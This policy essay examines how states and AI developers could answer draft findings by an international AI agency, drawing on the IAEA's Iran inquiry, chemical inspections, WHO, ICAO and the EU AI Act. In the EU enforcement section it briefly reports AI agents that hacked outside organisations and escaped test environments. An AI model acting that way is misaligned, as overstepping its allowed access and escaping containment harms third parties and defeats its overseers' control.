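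There may not be enough independent reviewers. The UN had 2,600 candidates, so many people seem willing to serve, but surely far fewer can run a demanding test on a leading model. The same organisation, METR, measured GPT-5.6 Sol and took part in both of the reviews above. If the agency hired such an organisation to run its tests, it would need someone else to review them.

Training more laboratories would take time. The OPCW offers beginners a preliminary competency test and pairs them with experienced laboratories to exchange staff. It holds only about two proficiency tests a year for environmental samples, so a laboratory that needs three good results in a row must wait a year or more. An AI agency would have to start training laboratories well before its first finding.

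A panel that judges inference can draw most of its members from outside the field of elicitation. A statistician with no connection to the industry could explain why 6 successes in 10 attempts do not establish a rate of 50%, and a network engineer could judge whether a practice network resembles a real one. Many people with these skills work outside AI companies. Specialists from the developers could give evidence, and panel members with nothing to gain from the result would decide how much of it to believe.

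## The right of reply for assessed states

A review panel can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but the assessed state often knows facts that neither the panel nor the secretariat does, such as what a building was for or which version of a model its company handed over. A right of reply lets the state add those facts to the record, though it also gives a guilty government a chance to stall.

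The right of reply has five parts. Staff must notify the state of what they suspect, in enough detail for it to answer. They must also give it access to the evidence, so that it can test the suspicion as well as deny it. The state then needs time to collect its own records, and a hearing, in writing or in person, before someone who has not yet decided. Finally, staff must respond to the state's answer by changing the finding or explaining why they have not. The right can fail if one part is missing. For example, a state that gets a hearing without the evidence can do little but protest, and staff who have no duty to respond can ignore a good answer.

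### Paragraph 19 of the nuclear model agreement

The rule that lets the IAEA's Board act without proof of diversion also contains a right of reply. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out this procedure:

1. The Director General reports the relevant information to the Board.
2. The Board examines it and finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.
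3. The Board considers how much assurance the inspections have given, and allows the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance".
4. The Board may then report the state to the Security Council and take the other measures in the Statute.

The paragraph gives the state a hearing, but it sets no period of notice, does not entitle the state to see the evidence, and does not oblige anyone to answer what the state says. The Board decides what is "reasonable". The opportunity also comes late, after staff have reported, so a state does better to persuade the staff before then. The word "reassurance" puts the burden on the state to remove a doubt, not merely to show that the case against it is weak.

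Two neighbouring paragraphs affect how useful the right of reply is. Under paragraph 21, the state can ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement and can take part in the discussion. Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand urgent action even if the state has already begun a formal dispute, so a state cannot use its reply to delay an urgent inspection. The state also cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration, which makes its reply to the Board more important.

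### Questions that Iran could answer

Iran's case is the longest test of a right of reply in arms control. In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan that listed open questions and set an order for settling them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007) reproduces the plan.

One question concerned old plutonium experiments at a research reactor in Tehran. Iran supplied measurements of the neutrons inside the reactor and details of how it had irradiated the material. IAEA staff used these to recalculate how much of one plutonium isotope the experiments should have produced. The new estimate was compatible with their samples, and they closed the question. Another question concerned particles of highly enriched uranium on containers at a waste site. Iran attributed them to leaking reactor fuel once stored there and supplied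 a report on the leaks, a problem the IAEA had helped with in the early 1990s. Iran's fuel records matched most of the particles, so staff accepted the explanation.

These replies worked because they gave staff information they could use in calculations. Both questions were narrow, and Iran had records that the agency lacked. By February 2008 staff had settled all six of the older issues in the plan.

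However, the plan contained terms that Iran could use to cause delay. Iran would discuss its polonium work only after staff had closed the earlier files, and a uranium mine only after they had closed the polonium file. The agency also agreed that once it had handed over its questions, "no other questions are left". No investigator can safely promise that, because answers may raise new questions and other evidence may turn up. In May 2011 Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, offered to receive further questions only after the agency had declared the plan complete and returned to routine inspections. The Director General refused.

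### Documents that Iran could see but not keep

The most serious allegations came from over a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings that a member state supplied. The material described Iranian work on a uranium compound known as "green salt", on high explosives, and on fitting a new payload into a missile. The agency had known of the material since 2005. In the work plan, the agency promised to give Iran access to what it held of this material, and Iran promised to give its assessment after "receiving all related documents".

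Staff shared information with Iran between February and May 2008, and Iran answered with a 117-page presentation. Iran confirmed some names, places and organisations but said the documents were forged and the data fabricated, and it focused on faults in the documents' form and format. It also complained that it had seen electronic versions but had received no copies it could use to prove the forgery.

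ElBaradei (2008) conceded in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. He thought that releasing the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon would assist his investigators. In another statement to the Board, he called on the governments that had supplied documents to let him share them. According to Common Dreams (2012), he wrote in his memoir that he had asked how he could "accuse a person without revealing the accusations against him".

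Staff nevertheless thought that Iran could say much more without copies. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2008), they regretted that Iran did not have copies but said that it could meanwhile mark which parts of the documents were true and which were false, produce the originals of letters it admitted existed, let inspectors interview people named in the file, and open three civilian workshops. They also offered to discuss how to protect Iran's conventional military secrets. Iran had taken none of these steps by September 2008.

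Both sides had reasonable arguments. With copies, Iranian specialists could have taken their time checking every date and reference number. Copies would probably not have settled whether the documents were forged, because the agency had few originals and nobody can test the paper and ink of an electronic file. But Iran could have opened a workshop to inspectors without having copies. The refusal to share them gave a government with something to hide an excuse that many others found reasonable, and the states that withheld permission are partly to blame for that.

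Iran had two further complaints about how the agency treated its replies. In a statement on Iran Watch, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, it objected that staff had shown slides of the allegations to member states before they had finished assessing its answers. In explanatory notes on the IAEA website, Iran also cited a complaint by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, that a Director General's report did not mention Iran's responses on several issues. An agency could meet both complaints with almost no extra work by attaching the state's reply to whatever it circulates.

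### From the 2011 annex to the 2015 assessment

On 8 November 2011 Director General Yukiya Amano sent the Board the whole case on Iran in an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011). By then more than ten member states had contributed information. Staff had questioned the government that had supplied the original documents about its forensic work on them, and had interviewed people involved, including a leading member of a nuclear smuggling network. The staff judged the information "overall, credible" and wrote that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on.

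The annex gave Iran the detailed notice it had lacked, but the Board received it at the same time. Amano had told the Board in September that he hoped to set out the case. On 30 October Iran invited his head of safeguards for discussions, and Amano replied on 2 November that the head of safeguards could come to discuss the issues in the forthcoming report. By the agency's account, Iran had not engaged substantively with the subject since August 2008, so it had a much weaker claim to more time. Even so, the agency could have sent Iran a draft a few weeks earlier with little harm.

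The same report contained a smaller claim that staff later dropped. They had measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium material at a laboratory in Tehran than the 270.7 kilograms that Iran had declared, a shortfall of about 7%. Iran sent an explanation six days before the report came out, and staff said they were working with Iran on the discrepancy. Readers could take it as a possible sign of missing uranium for about three years, until staff re-evaluated it in 2014 and concluded that it was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements.

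Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing on a procedure. Common Dreams reported that Iran wanted a fixed list of topics, with each one "concluded" as soon as Iran had answered the questions and handed over the information requested. The IAEA would not accept that limit. Under such a rule, an assessed state could use its right of reply to end the inquiry, since even a bad answer would close the topic.

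The procedure that finally worked had a timetable. The IAEA and Iran signed a road-map on 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) records the steps that followed. Iran sent written explanations on 15 August, and IAEA staff returned questions on 8 September, a week before their deadline. For each topic, staff listed the original indicators, what they had learned since 2011, and what they still wanted to know. Experts met in Iran on seven days in September and October. Staff held a closing meeting with Iran on 24 November and issued the assessment on 2 December, less than five months after the road-map was signed.

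The replies changed some conclusions and left others standing.

| Subject | Iran's reply | What staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, precise detonators | Safety after explosive accidents, and later oil drilling | They suit a nuclear device, but civilian and conventional military use is growing |
| A system for firing explosives at many points | A conventional military purpose | It suits a nuclear device and a small number of other uses |
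| A building at the Parchin military site | A store for chemicals used to make explosives | The samples and satellite images do not support this |
| Computer models of a nuclear explosive device | No such studies ever took place | Iran did make them before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but they were incomplete and fragmented |

Staff checked these answers. Iran first listed five accidents that it said had prompted the detonator work, but staff found that these did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the programme. Iran then listed six more, of which at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The oil-drilling explanation, by contrast, was consistent with industry practice. On the firing system, staff said what the technology could be used for but not which use they thought more likely, so it is unclear whether they believed Iran. A duty to respond should require staff to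 make that judgement or say that they cannot.

Staff still concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. They now added that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and that they had no credible sign of it after 2009. They no longer suspected, as they had in 2011, that some work might be continuing. New intelligence and inspections contributed to these changes, as did Iran's replies.

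Parchin shows how much a state can gain from delay. The agency first asked to visit the site in February 2012 but did not take samples there until September 2015. In between, satellite images appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. Inspectors found no explosives chamber inside. Staff wrote that the changes had "seriously undermined" their ability to verify but did not treat them as proof of guilt, and a state that expects no stronger response has little reason to leave a site alone.

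On 15 December 2015 the IAEA Board noted that Iran had completed the road-map on schedule and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". Staff had received no new information since 2011 on three of the twelve topics, and on a fourth they had confirmed only that two workshops existed. RFE/RL's *IAEA Closes Decade-Long Probe Of Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that closure removed an obstacle to carrying out the July deal. The prospect of sanctions relief probably did more to make Iran answer on time than any procedural rule, and the same deal gave the Board a reason to stop asking. After the closure, the IAEA's *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016) circulated Iran's own summary of the assessment. Other disputes followed, and in June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant over undeclared material at different sites.

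### Chemical inspections: 72 hours, 20 days, 30 days

The Chemical Weapons Convention fixes in advance what Iran and the IAEA spent years negotiating. Any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex sets three deadlines for the report:

- Within 72 hours of returning to their usual workplace, inspectors give the Director-General a preliminary report. The Director-General promptly sends it to the inspected state, the state that made the request and the Executive Council.
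- Within 20 days of the end of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report.
- Within 30 days of the end of the inspection, the final report goes to the Director-General for distribution.

The inspected state therefore has at most about ten days to comment on the draft, and probably fewer, since staff need time to consider its comments. It can propose any change. Staff must consider each proposal and adopt it "wherever possible", but they make the final decision. The state can also identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that it considers confidential and wants to keep inside the Secretariat, but it has no right to remove a finding because it is embarrassing.

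During the inspection, the state can protect secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only rooms they choose at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. Iran refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling because the modelling had conventional military uses. Under a rule like this, it would have had to offer an alternative.

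No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these deadlines have been tried only in exercises. The comparison with Iran therefore sets a rule that has never been used against a complicated real case, and an accused government might find ways around the rule that nobody foresaw in 1992. Letting the state read a draft is still a sound idea, because it allows the state to correct the report without giving it the power to block it.

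### Toronto and the World Health Organization

On 23 April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Toronto because of SARS, a new and sometimes fatal respiratory disease. It considered the size of the outbreak, the spread of the disease within the city and the export of cases to other countries, and it planned to reassess after about three weeks. The treaty then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it gave an affected country no procedure for answering advice about SARS.

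Canada protested at once, arguing that the disease was largely confined to hospitals and that the outbreak was coming under control. Ontario's health minister, Tony Clement, travelled to Geneva with a delegation to make the case. On 29 April the WHO announced that it would withdraw the advice the next day. It cited the falling number of cases and the 20 days since the last infection in the wider community. Canada had also promised stronger screening at its airports.

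Canada's reply took six days and may well have corrected an overcautious judgment. But it combined new facts, a promise to act and heavy political pressure, and an outsider cannot tell which persuaded the WHO. A poorer country might not have got a minister to Geneva so quickly. Then in late May doctors discovered a second wave that had spread unnoticed in a Toronto hospital, and the WHO put the city back on its list of places with local transmission. The second wave shows that an honest government can be mistaken about its own situation, though it does not prove that lifting the travel advice was wrong, because infections inside a hospital pose less danger to visitors.

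Since states rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, the rules have given a country a hearing on whether an outbreak there is an international emergency. If the country and the Director-General disagree about this for more than 48 hours, the Director-General follows the Emergency Committee procedure. Article 49 requires the Director-General to invite the country to present its views to the committee and to tell it the date and agenda in advance. The country may not ask for a postponement to prepare.

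The same article lets the country propose ending the emergency or the accompanying recommendations, and argue for this before the committee. Temporary recommendations also expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A country that loses the first hearing can therefore return with better evidence, which makes the ban on postponement easier to accept.

### Aviation: answer first, publication later

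The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a government lets a company keep a licence even though the company does not meet minimum international standards, and that this creates an immediate risk to international flights.

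If auditors suspect such a case, they tell the government and send the evidence to a committee at headquarters. The government has about two weeks to show that the auditors were wrong or to remove the danger, for instance by suspending the airline's licence. If the committee is not satisfied, ICAO confirms the concern and informs other governments. It normally informs the public if the government has not solved the problem after about 90 days.

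ICAO auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its regulator certified airlines. By March, Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights by Thai airlines. In June, when Thailand's time to reply had run out, ICAO put a public red flag against the country. It removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand had begun to certify its airlines again under stricter rules. Thailand did not get the finding reversed by argument, and its time to reply was mainly time to repair the system.

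Staged publication protects a government from public embarrassment over an error it can correct in a few days. Other states learn of a confirmed danger before the public does. This suits aviation, because states can refuse flights at their own borders, but they could not stop a leaked AI model that way.

### When a reply helps and when it delays

A reply is most likely to correct an error when it contains information that staff can check without trusting the state, such as Iran's reactor measurements and fuel records. Iran's blanket denial of nuclear modelling offered nothing staff could check independently, and it carried little weight in the final assessment. Replies are also more useful when the question is specific, such as "which fuel leaked, and when?" A request to "explain your intentions" seldom gets a useful answer.

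A state benefits from delay when the evidence can change in the meantime, as at Parchin, when the state can choose the order of the questions, or when the penalty starts only after the last answer. But an innocent government may also stall, to protect a military secret or because its ministries disagree about what to reveal, so staff who treat every late answer as an admission of guilt will make mistakes. If the rules attach the same consequence to every missed deadline, staff do not have to guess at motives.

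A deadline for the state is fairer if the agency must meet one too. If the governments that supplied decisive evidence refuse to release it, the accused state's deadline for replying on that point should be paused. Some national courts appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate in Britain, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. An AI agency could do the same for states. The advocate usually cannot discuss the evidence with the person after seeing it, and so may miss an innocent explanation, but this arrangement would still have been better than what Iran received in 2008.

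### Limits for an AI agency

A developer can replace a model in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could rebuild a uranium plant. If staff sent a draft finding and waited a month for the state's reply, the system might by then have different weights, new safety filters or better tools. Staff should therefore secure the sealed copy of the model that would also be needed for re-testing before notifying the state, and the finding should cover only that version.

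The following is a proposed timetable for findings that could lead to restrictions on a system. It is shorter than the OPCW's because AI evidence is mostly files, which staff can send immediately.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff seal the copy, then send the state a draft finding, the settings, the scoring rules and the records of the test runs that decided the result |
| 3 | The state reports simple errors, such as the wrong model version or a broken tool |
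| 10 | The state sends its full written answer with evidence |
| 12 | Staff hear the state, with a member of the scientific review panel present |
| 17 | Staff issue or withdraw the finding, answer each material point, and attach the state's reply |

As in the health regulations, the state could not postpone the hearing. It could have one extension of a week if staff had sent records late, or if it named a specific test that could settle the matter in that time. Seventeen days is still too long for an emergency, so staff would need the power to order a short pause first and hear the state afterwards. A country with few AI specialists would struggle to meet any of these deadlines, so the agency should pay for an independent adviser of the country's choice.

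Giving the state the records of the test runs that decided the finding would expose some test questions. Staff could show the records at a secure site and then retire the exposed questions, but every dispute would use up part of the test collection. That loss is worth accepting when the state is disputing a restriction, but hard to justify for a minor complaint.

A state might reply that its developer has already fixed the problem. Aviation auditors can accept grounding an aeroplane as a solution, but an AI system with a new filter still has the old weights, and someone may be able to remove the filter. The agency should therefore treat the reply as a request to assess a new version and leave its finding on the old one in place. To test the new version, staff would have to try to restore the capability, including by further training, because a model trained to refuse a task may still be able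 to do it. They would also need to know where every copy of the old version was.

A system may also become more dangerous during the reply period, because the developer could continue training it or connect it to better tools. The state has no reason to volunteer this information, so the treaty should require it to report such changes until the procedure ends. The state should also have to prevent any release of the weights while it uses its right to reply, since a release on day 9 would make the hearing on day 12 almost pointless. If it fails to prevent a release, staff should be free to issue the finding immediately.

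The treaty should also specify in advance what happens if the state or the developer alters the evidence after notice. In Iran's case, staff could only report that the work at Parchin had harmed their inspection. An AI agency could let a draft finding stand unless the state disproves it on the sealed copy, whatever has happened to the system since. An innocent state would lose little, because the copy that could clear it would still exist. If staff never obtained a copy, perhaps because the developer deleted the model first, they should report the deletion and leave the capability unproven. The treaty could make deletion after notice a separate breach.

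## The right of reply for developers

A government that wants to answer a draft finding has to get most of its facts from the developer. But treaties are agreements between states, so a company usually has no standing under them. A developer that thinks an international body has treated it unfairly must persuade its government to speak for it.

A developer's government can refuse to take up its complaint. In 1970 the International Court of Justice ruled on Barcelona Traction, an electricity company that was registered in Canada, operated in Spain and, according to Belgium, had mostly Belgian shareholders. Canada had taken up the company's complaint against Spain and later dropped it. The court held that Belgium could not pursue the complaint, because the claim belonged to the country of registration. It added that a government may decide for itself whether to protect a company, and may stop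 for political reasons unrelated to the case.

An AI developer could go unheard in the same way. Its government might drop the company's case in exchange for a concession elsewhere, or might welcome a restriction on a company it dislikes. The government could also be the suspect. If the agency's staff thought a defence ministry was secretly running a stronger version of a commercial model, the ministry would help write the state's reply and could blame the company. If a developer trains its model in a data centre abroad, the assessed state might not be its home state and might have little interest in defending it.

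### How the European Union hears developers

The closest law in force is the EU's AI Act, which binds companies directly. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

*Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the computing used in training passes a threshold. The second is for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex lists the criteria for that decision, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

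A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, because the model remains classified as a systemic risk if the Commission is not persuaded. The two weeks start as soon as the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers allocate their computing well in advance. They may therefore have to argue about a model's capabilities before anyone can measure them.

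The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the category. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.

Article 52 does not mention a reply from the developer before a designation. The developer can request a reassessment six months afterwards, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. This helps a developer that has made its model safer, but not one whose model the Commission misjudged from the start, because the reasons against that decision are not new.

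Such a developer would have to rely on general EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a person the right to be heard before an individual measure that would harm them is taken. A company can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it, but bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision. An AI agency could copy the right to reassessment but should accept old evidence that its staff overlooked.

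In July 2026, the European Commission adopted more detailed rules for testing models and fining developers, which do not cover designation. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* also entitles the developer to the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can see the rest of the file, and they may not tell the developer what it contains. The developer can choose experts who understand the tests, but they cannot ask its engineers to explain a strange result they find there.

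The Commission can demand as much access for its tests as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions but leaves it without its own record of the test. Under such a rule, a developer could hardly answer a finding unless the testers kept complete logs and later disclosed the relevant ones.

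Developers may object to an outside expert the Commission has appointed. The Commission's criteria include whether the expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. But an objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria, which few objections could do. The Commission may also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, and the regulation does not exclude someone who supported the alert about the same model. An AI agency should keep those roles separate, since someone who has raised a suspicion may want the test to confirm it.

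| Commission decision | Developer's chance to answer |
|---|---|
| Classifying a model that crosses the computing threshold | With its notification, and the developer must prove its case |
| Designating another model | Article 52 provides none beforehand, and a reassessment request must wait six months |
| Imposing a fine | At least 21 days after the preliminary findings |
| Ordering urgent interim measures | The July rules provide none beforehand |

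Interim measures can keep a model off the market before the Commission has opened formal proceedings. The Commission can order them only if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected to this power in the draft, arguing that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not the models inside them, and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard. The final text kept the power without adding a hearing. CCIA Europe represents technology companies and has an obvious interest in weaker enforcement, but it was right about the missing hearing. The Commission could have let developers reply within a few days of an order without delaying any emergency measure.

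By early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have designated any models as posing systemic risk or published the list of such models that Article 52 requires. Enforcement has instead begun with requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them, including Chinese ones. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

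By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. Because developers have so far supplied most of the facts, their right to answer someone else's finding has hardly mattered.

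### Medicines and vaccines at the WHO

The World Health Organization has assessed private manufacturers' products since 1987, when it began advising UN agencies on which vaccines to buy. This programme, called prequalification, now also covers medicines, diagnostic tests and other products. A manufacturer applies, WHO staff and outside experts examine its data and factories, and UNICEF and other buyers use the resulting list.

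In WHO's vaccine procedure, the manufacturer speaks for itself, but its government also has a role. A draft revision (WHO, 2026) requires the manufacturer to tell its national regulator about the application, ask it to take part and authorise it to discuss the relevant information. An AI agency could require the same of developers. This would give the agency the government's technical knowledge without letting the government decide what the developer may say.

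WHO's *What We Do* describes several points at which a manufacturer can respond. Before an inspection, the manufacturer receives the inspectors' names and CVs and has ten days to object to an inspector in writing. Inspectors discuss their observations with the manufacturer during the visit, and the manufacturer must report its corrections within 30 days. If its response is late or inadequate, WHO may issue a notice of concern, a letter that also warns buyers. WHO publishes the notice immediately if public health is in urgent danger or the manufacturer has falsified data. More serious doubts can lead to a notice of suspension.

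A company that disagrees with a notice of concern can email the inspection team's leader, who must have the matter investigated and reply within 15 days. If the company is not satisfied with the reply, it can write to the director of the department. This is quick and cheap, but both officials belong to the organisation that issued the notice. The WHO says that companies generally accept the facts and may dispute the level of risk. An outside opinion would help in such disagreements. Many disputes over AI findings would probably be similar, with the developer accepting the test results but not the conclusion.

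Companies do get notices withdrawn. WHO withdrew one about Bombay Bioresearch Center, an Indian firm, after accepting its corrections and explanations and inspecting it again. The summary does not show whether the firm persuaded the inspectors that they had been wrong or mainly fixed its faults. An AI agency should record these outcomes separately, since only the first indicates that the original finding was wrong.

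If someone complains about a prequalified diagnostic test, WHO notifies the manufacturer first and reviews the manufacturer's own investigation. WHO reserves the right to publish the results, in draft or final form. The manufacturer can ask it to protect commercial secrets but cannot suppress an unfavourable result.

In Devex's *WHO product review process needs better clarity*, a Duke University researcher said that many groups did not fully understand the procedures and timelines of the WHO's prequalification programme. The programme's director replied that parts of the researchers' report contained "misrepresentations and factual errors". Whoever was right about the details, a procedure that seems clear to its staff can confuse a company using it for the first time.

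Prequalification also has lower stakes than an AI restriction might. Manufacturers volunteer because they want to sell to UN agencies. In its procedure for biological medicines, WHO (2021) says that listing is not approval, which only national authorities can give. A manufacturer that loses its listing may still sell its product wherever national law allows. A developer ordered to stop by an AI agency would need a stronger form of appeal than an email to the department that gave the order.

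### What AI testers show developers before publication

Organisations that test AI models usually need the developer's consent, and many have given developers considerable influence in return. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. It planned to work with its UK counterpart and give the companies feedback on safety. When the UK institute published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours such as Red and Purple. Anonymity protected the developers but would make a capability finding useless, because users and governments could not tell which model had the dangerous capability.

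METR has been frank about such limits in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and elsewhere. In 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.

A developer, like a state, should see a draft so that it can point out errors. It should not have a right to approve the draft, because it could then remove conclusions that are correct but embarrassing. Even if the developer never used that right, testers might soften their wording to avoid an argument. An AI agency should make the final decision, publish the changes the developer requested and say which ones staff accepted, leaving out only genuine secrets.

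### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treated a foreign competitor differently. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, and that the American models did better on nearly all of them. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* adds that CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use and much easier to hijack or trick into unsafe answers. CAISI also found that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

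It is unclear whether CAISI showed DeepSeek a draft. The company could have commented on whether the testers had used its recommended settings, and on which safety filters a business would normally add to a downloaded model. It might also have asked who decided which narratives were inaccurate. Some of its answers would surely have been self-serving, and they might not have changed the main results. But CAISI could easily have published them beside its own findings.

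The announcement made the report look more partisan. NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. When a politician's slogan appears beside a measurement, readers may struggle to separate the two, and a government that dislikes the measurement has an excuse to dismiss it.

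CAISI's staff were more careful. In a later evaluation, NIST (2025) warned that scores for agreement with Communist Party positions were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because the testers had added questions. A fair-minded developer would request this sort of caveat. CAISI is also a main contact point for American AI companies, so it works with those companies and judges their competitors. An international agency would have members on both sides of that rivalry, so it should keep politicians' statements out of its announcements and attach the developer's reply to the finding.

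### Direct standing and the danger of capture

An AI treaty could let developers reply to a finding without asking their government's permission. The UN Ombudsperson is a precedent, since private people can apply to that office directly. Direct replies would also let the agency's staff compare the developer's account with the government's. If a ministry and a company disagreed about which model was running in a data centre, staff would know what to check next.

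Governments may dislike being contradicted by their own companies, especially on security. As a compromise, the developer could send its reply to the agency and its own government at the same time, and the government could add comments but not withhold any of the reply. This would not help a company that fears punishment at home. The agency's staff could accept a confidential statement from such a company, but they would have to confirm it independently, because they could hardly publish it or let the government answer it.

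The main objection to direct standing is that large developers already have too much influence. They know their systems better than any inspector, can supply tools and computing for the tests, and may later hire the people who assess them. Stewart's argument that global regulators favour well-organised businesses applies here. Closer contact between testers and developers could increase that influence. The AI Office has sought experts' advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Testers who worked inside a company for months would learn much more about its systems, but would also come to depend on the goodwill of its staff.

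However, denying developers a formal reply would not remove this influence. A leading company can shape a finding long before anyone writes a draft, by advising the agency's staff on suitable tasks or explaining why a poor result is unrepresentative. A small company, or a foreign one without contacts at the agency, has no such opportunity. OpenAI could review METR's report on Sol under a contract, but DeepSeek had no comparable agreement with CAISI. A formal right of reply would therefore help outsiders most, and the case for direct standing seems stronger than the case against it, provided the agency also controls informal contact.

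An AI agency could reduce the risk of capture with a few rules:

- A developer may correct facts, challenge the method and propose a specific test, but it cannot veto a finding or choose the testers.
- Staff log every conversation with a developer about a pending finding, including those before the draft, and publish the log afterwards without the secrets.
- Every developer gets the same documents and deadlines, and the agency pays for an independent adviser if a small one cannot afford its own.
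- Staff can reopen a clearance if the developer misled them, as the Commission can reopen a closed case that rested on incorrect information.
- Staff who assess a company may not take a job with it for a fixed period.
- Other affected companies may comment too. Under the EU's rules, a business that builds on a model and complains about its developer can give its views before the Commission closes the resulting proceedings.

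The developer's deadline should normally be the same as the state's, because two separate rounds of replies would double the delay. Both would receive the draft on the same day, with different parts removed for each if necessary. The 21 days the EU allows before a fine would be too long if a company was about to release the model, but reasonable if staff had already paused the release.

### Open-weight models

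When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of businesses may run copies that the developer cannot see or control. The developer may have lost interest, closed down or never revealed its name, and it may be in a country that has not joined the treaty. In any of these cases, the agency might receive no reply to a draft finding.

In the EU, an open licence does not by itself exempt a developer from the rules. Arab 48 explains that some open-source models, but not those with systemic risk, need less documentation. The law therefore still identifies a responsible company. But that company may be unable to carry out an order, and CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

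Businesses that run the model would bear much of the cost of a restriction. A hospital can explain how it uses the model and what would happen if it had to stop, but it probably knows little about how the model was trained. An AI agency should therefore publish the draft finding without its secret parts, identify the exact weights by their cryptographic hash, and invite anyone to comment within a fixed period. It could ask websites that host the weights to suspend downloads during that period. Independent scientists could download the same weights before the suspension and repeat the tests, and their results would be more useful than most written replies.

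Public comments might not be enough, because everyone could assume that someone else would check the finding. The agency could appoint an independent specialist to argue against the finding, with access to the full file and money for further tests. This would matter most if the treaty put the burden of proof on developers, as Article 52 does for models above the threshold. Without the specialist, an absent developer would lose automatically, even if the finding was wrong.

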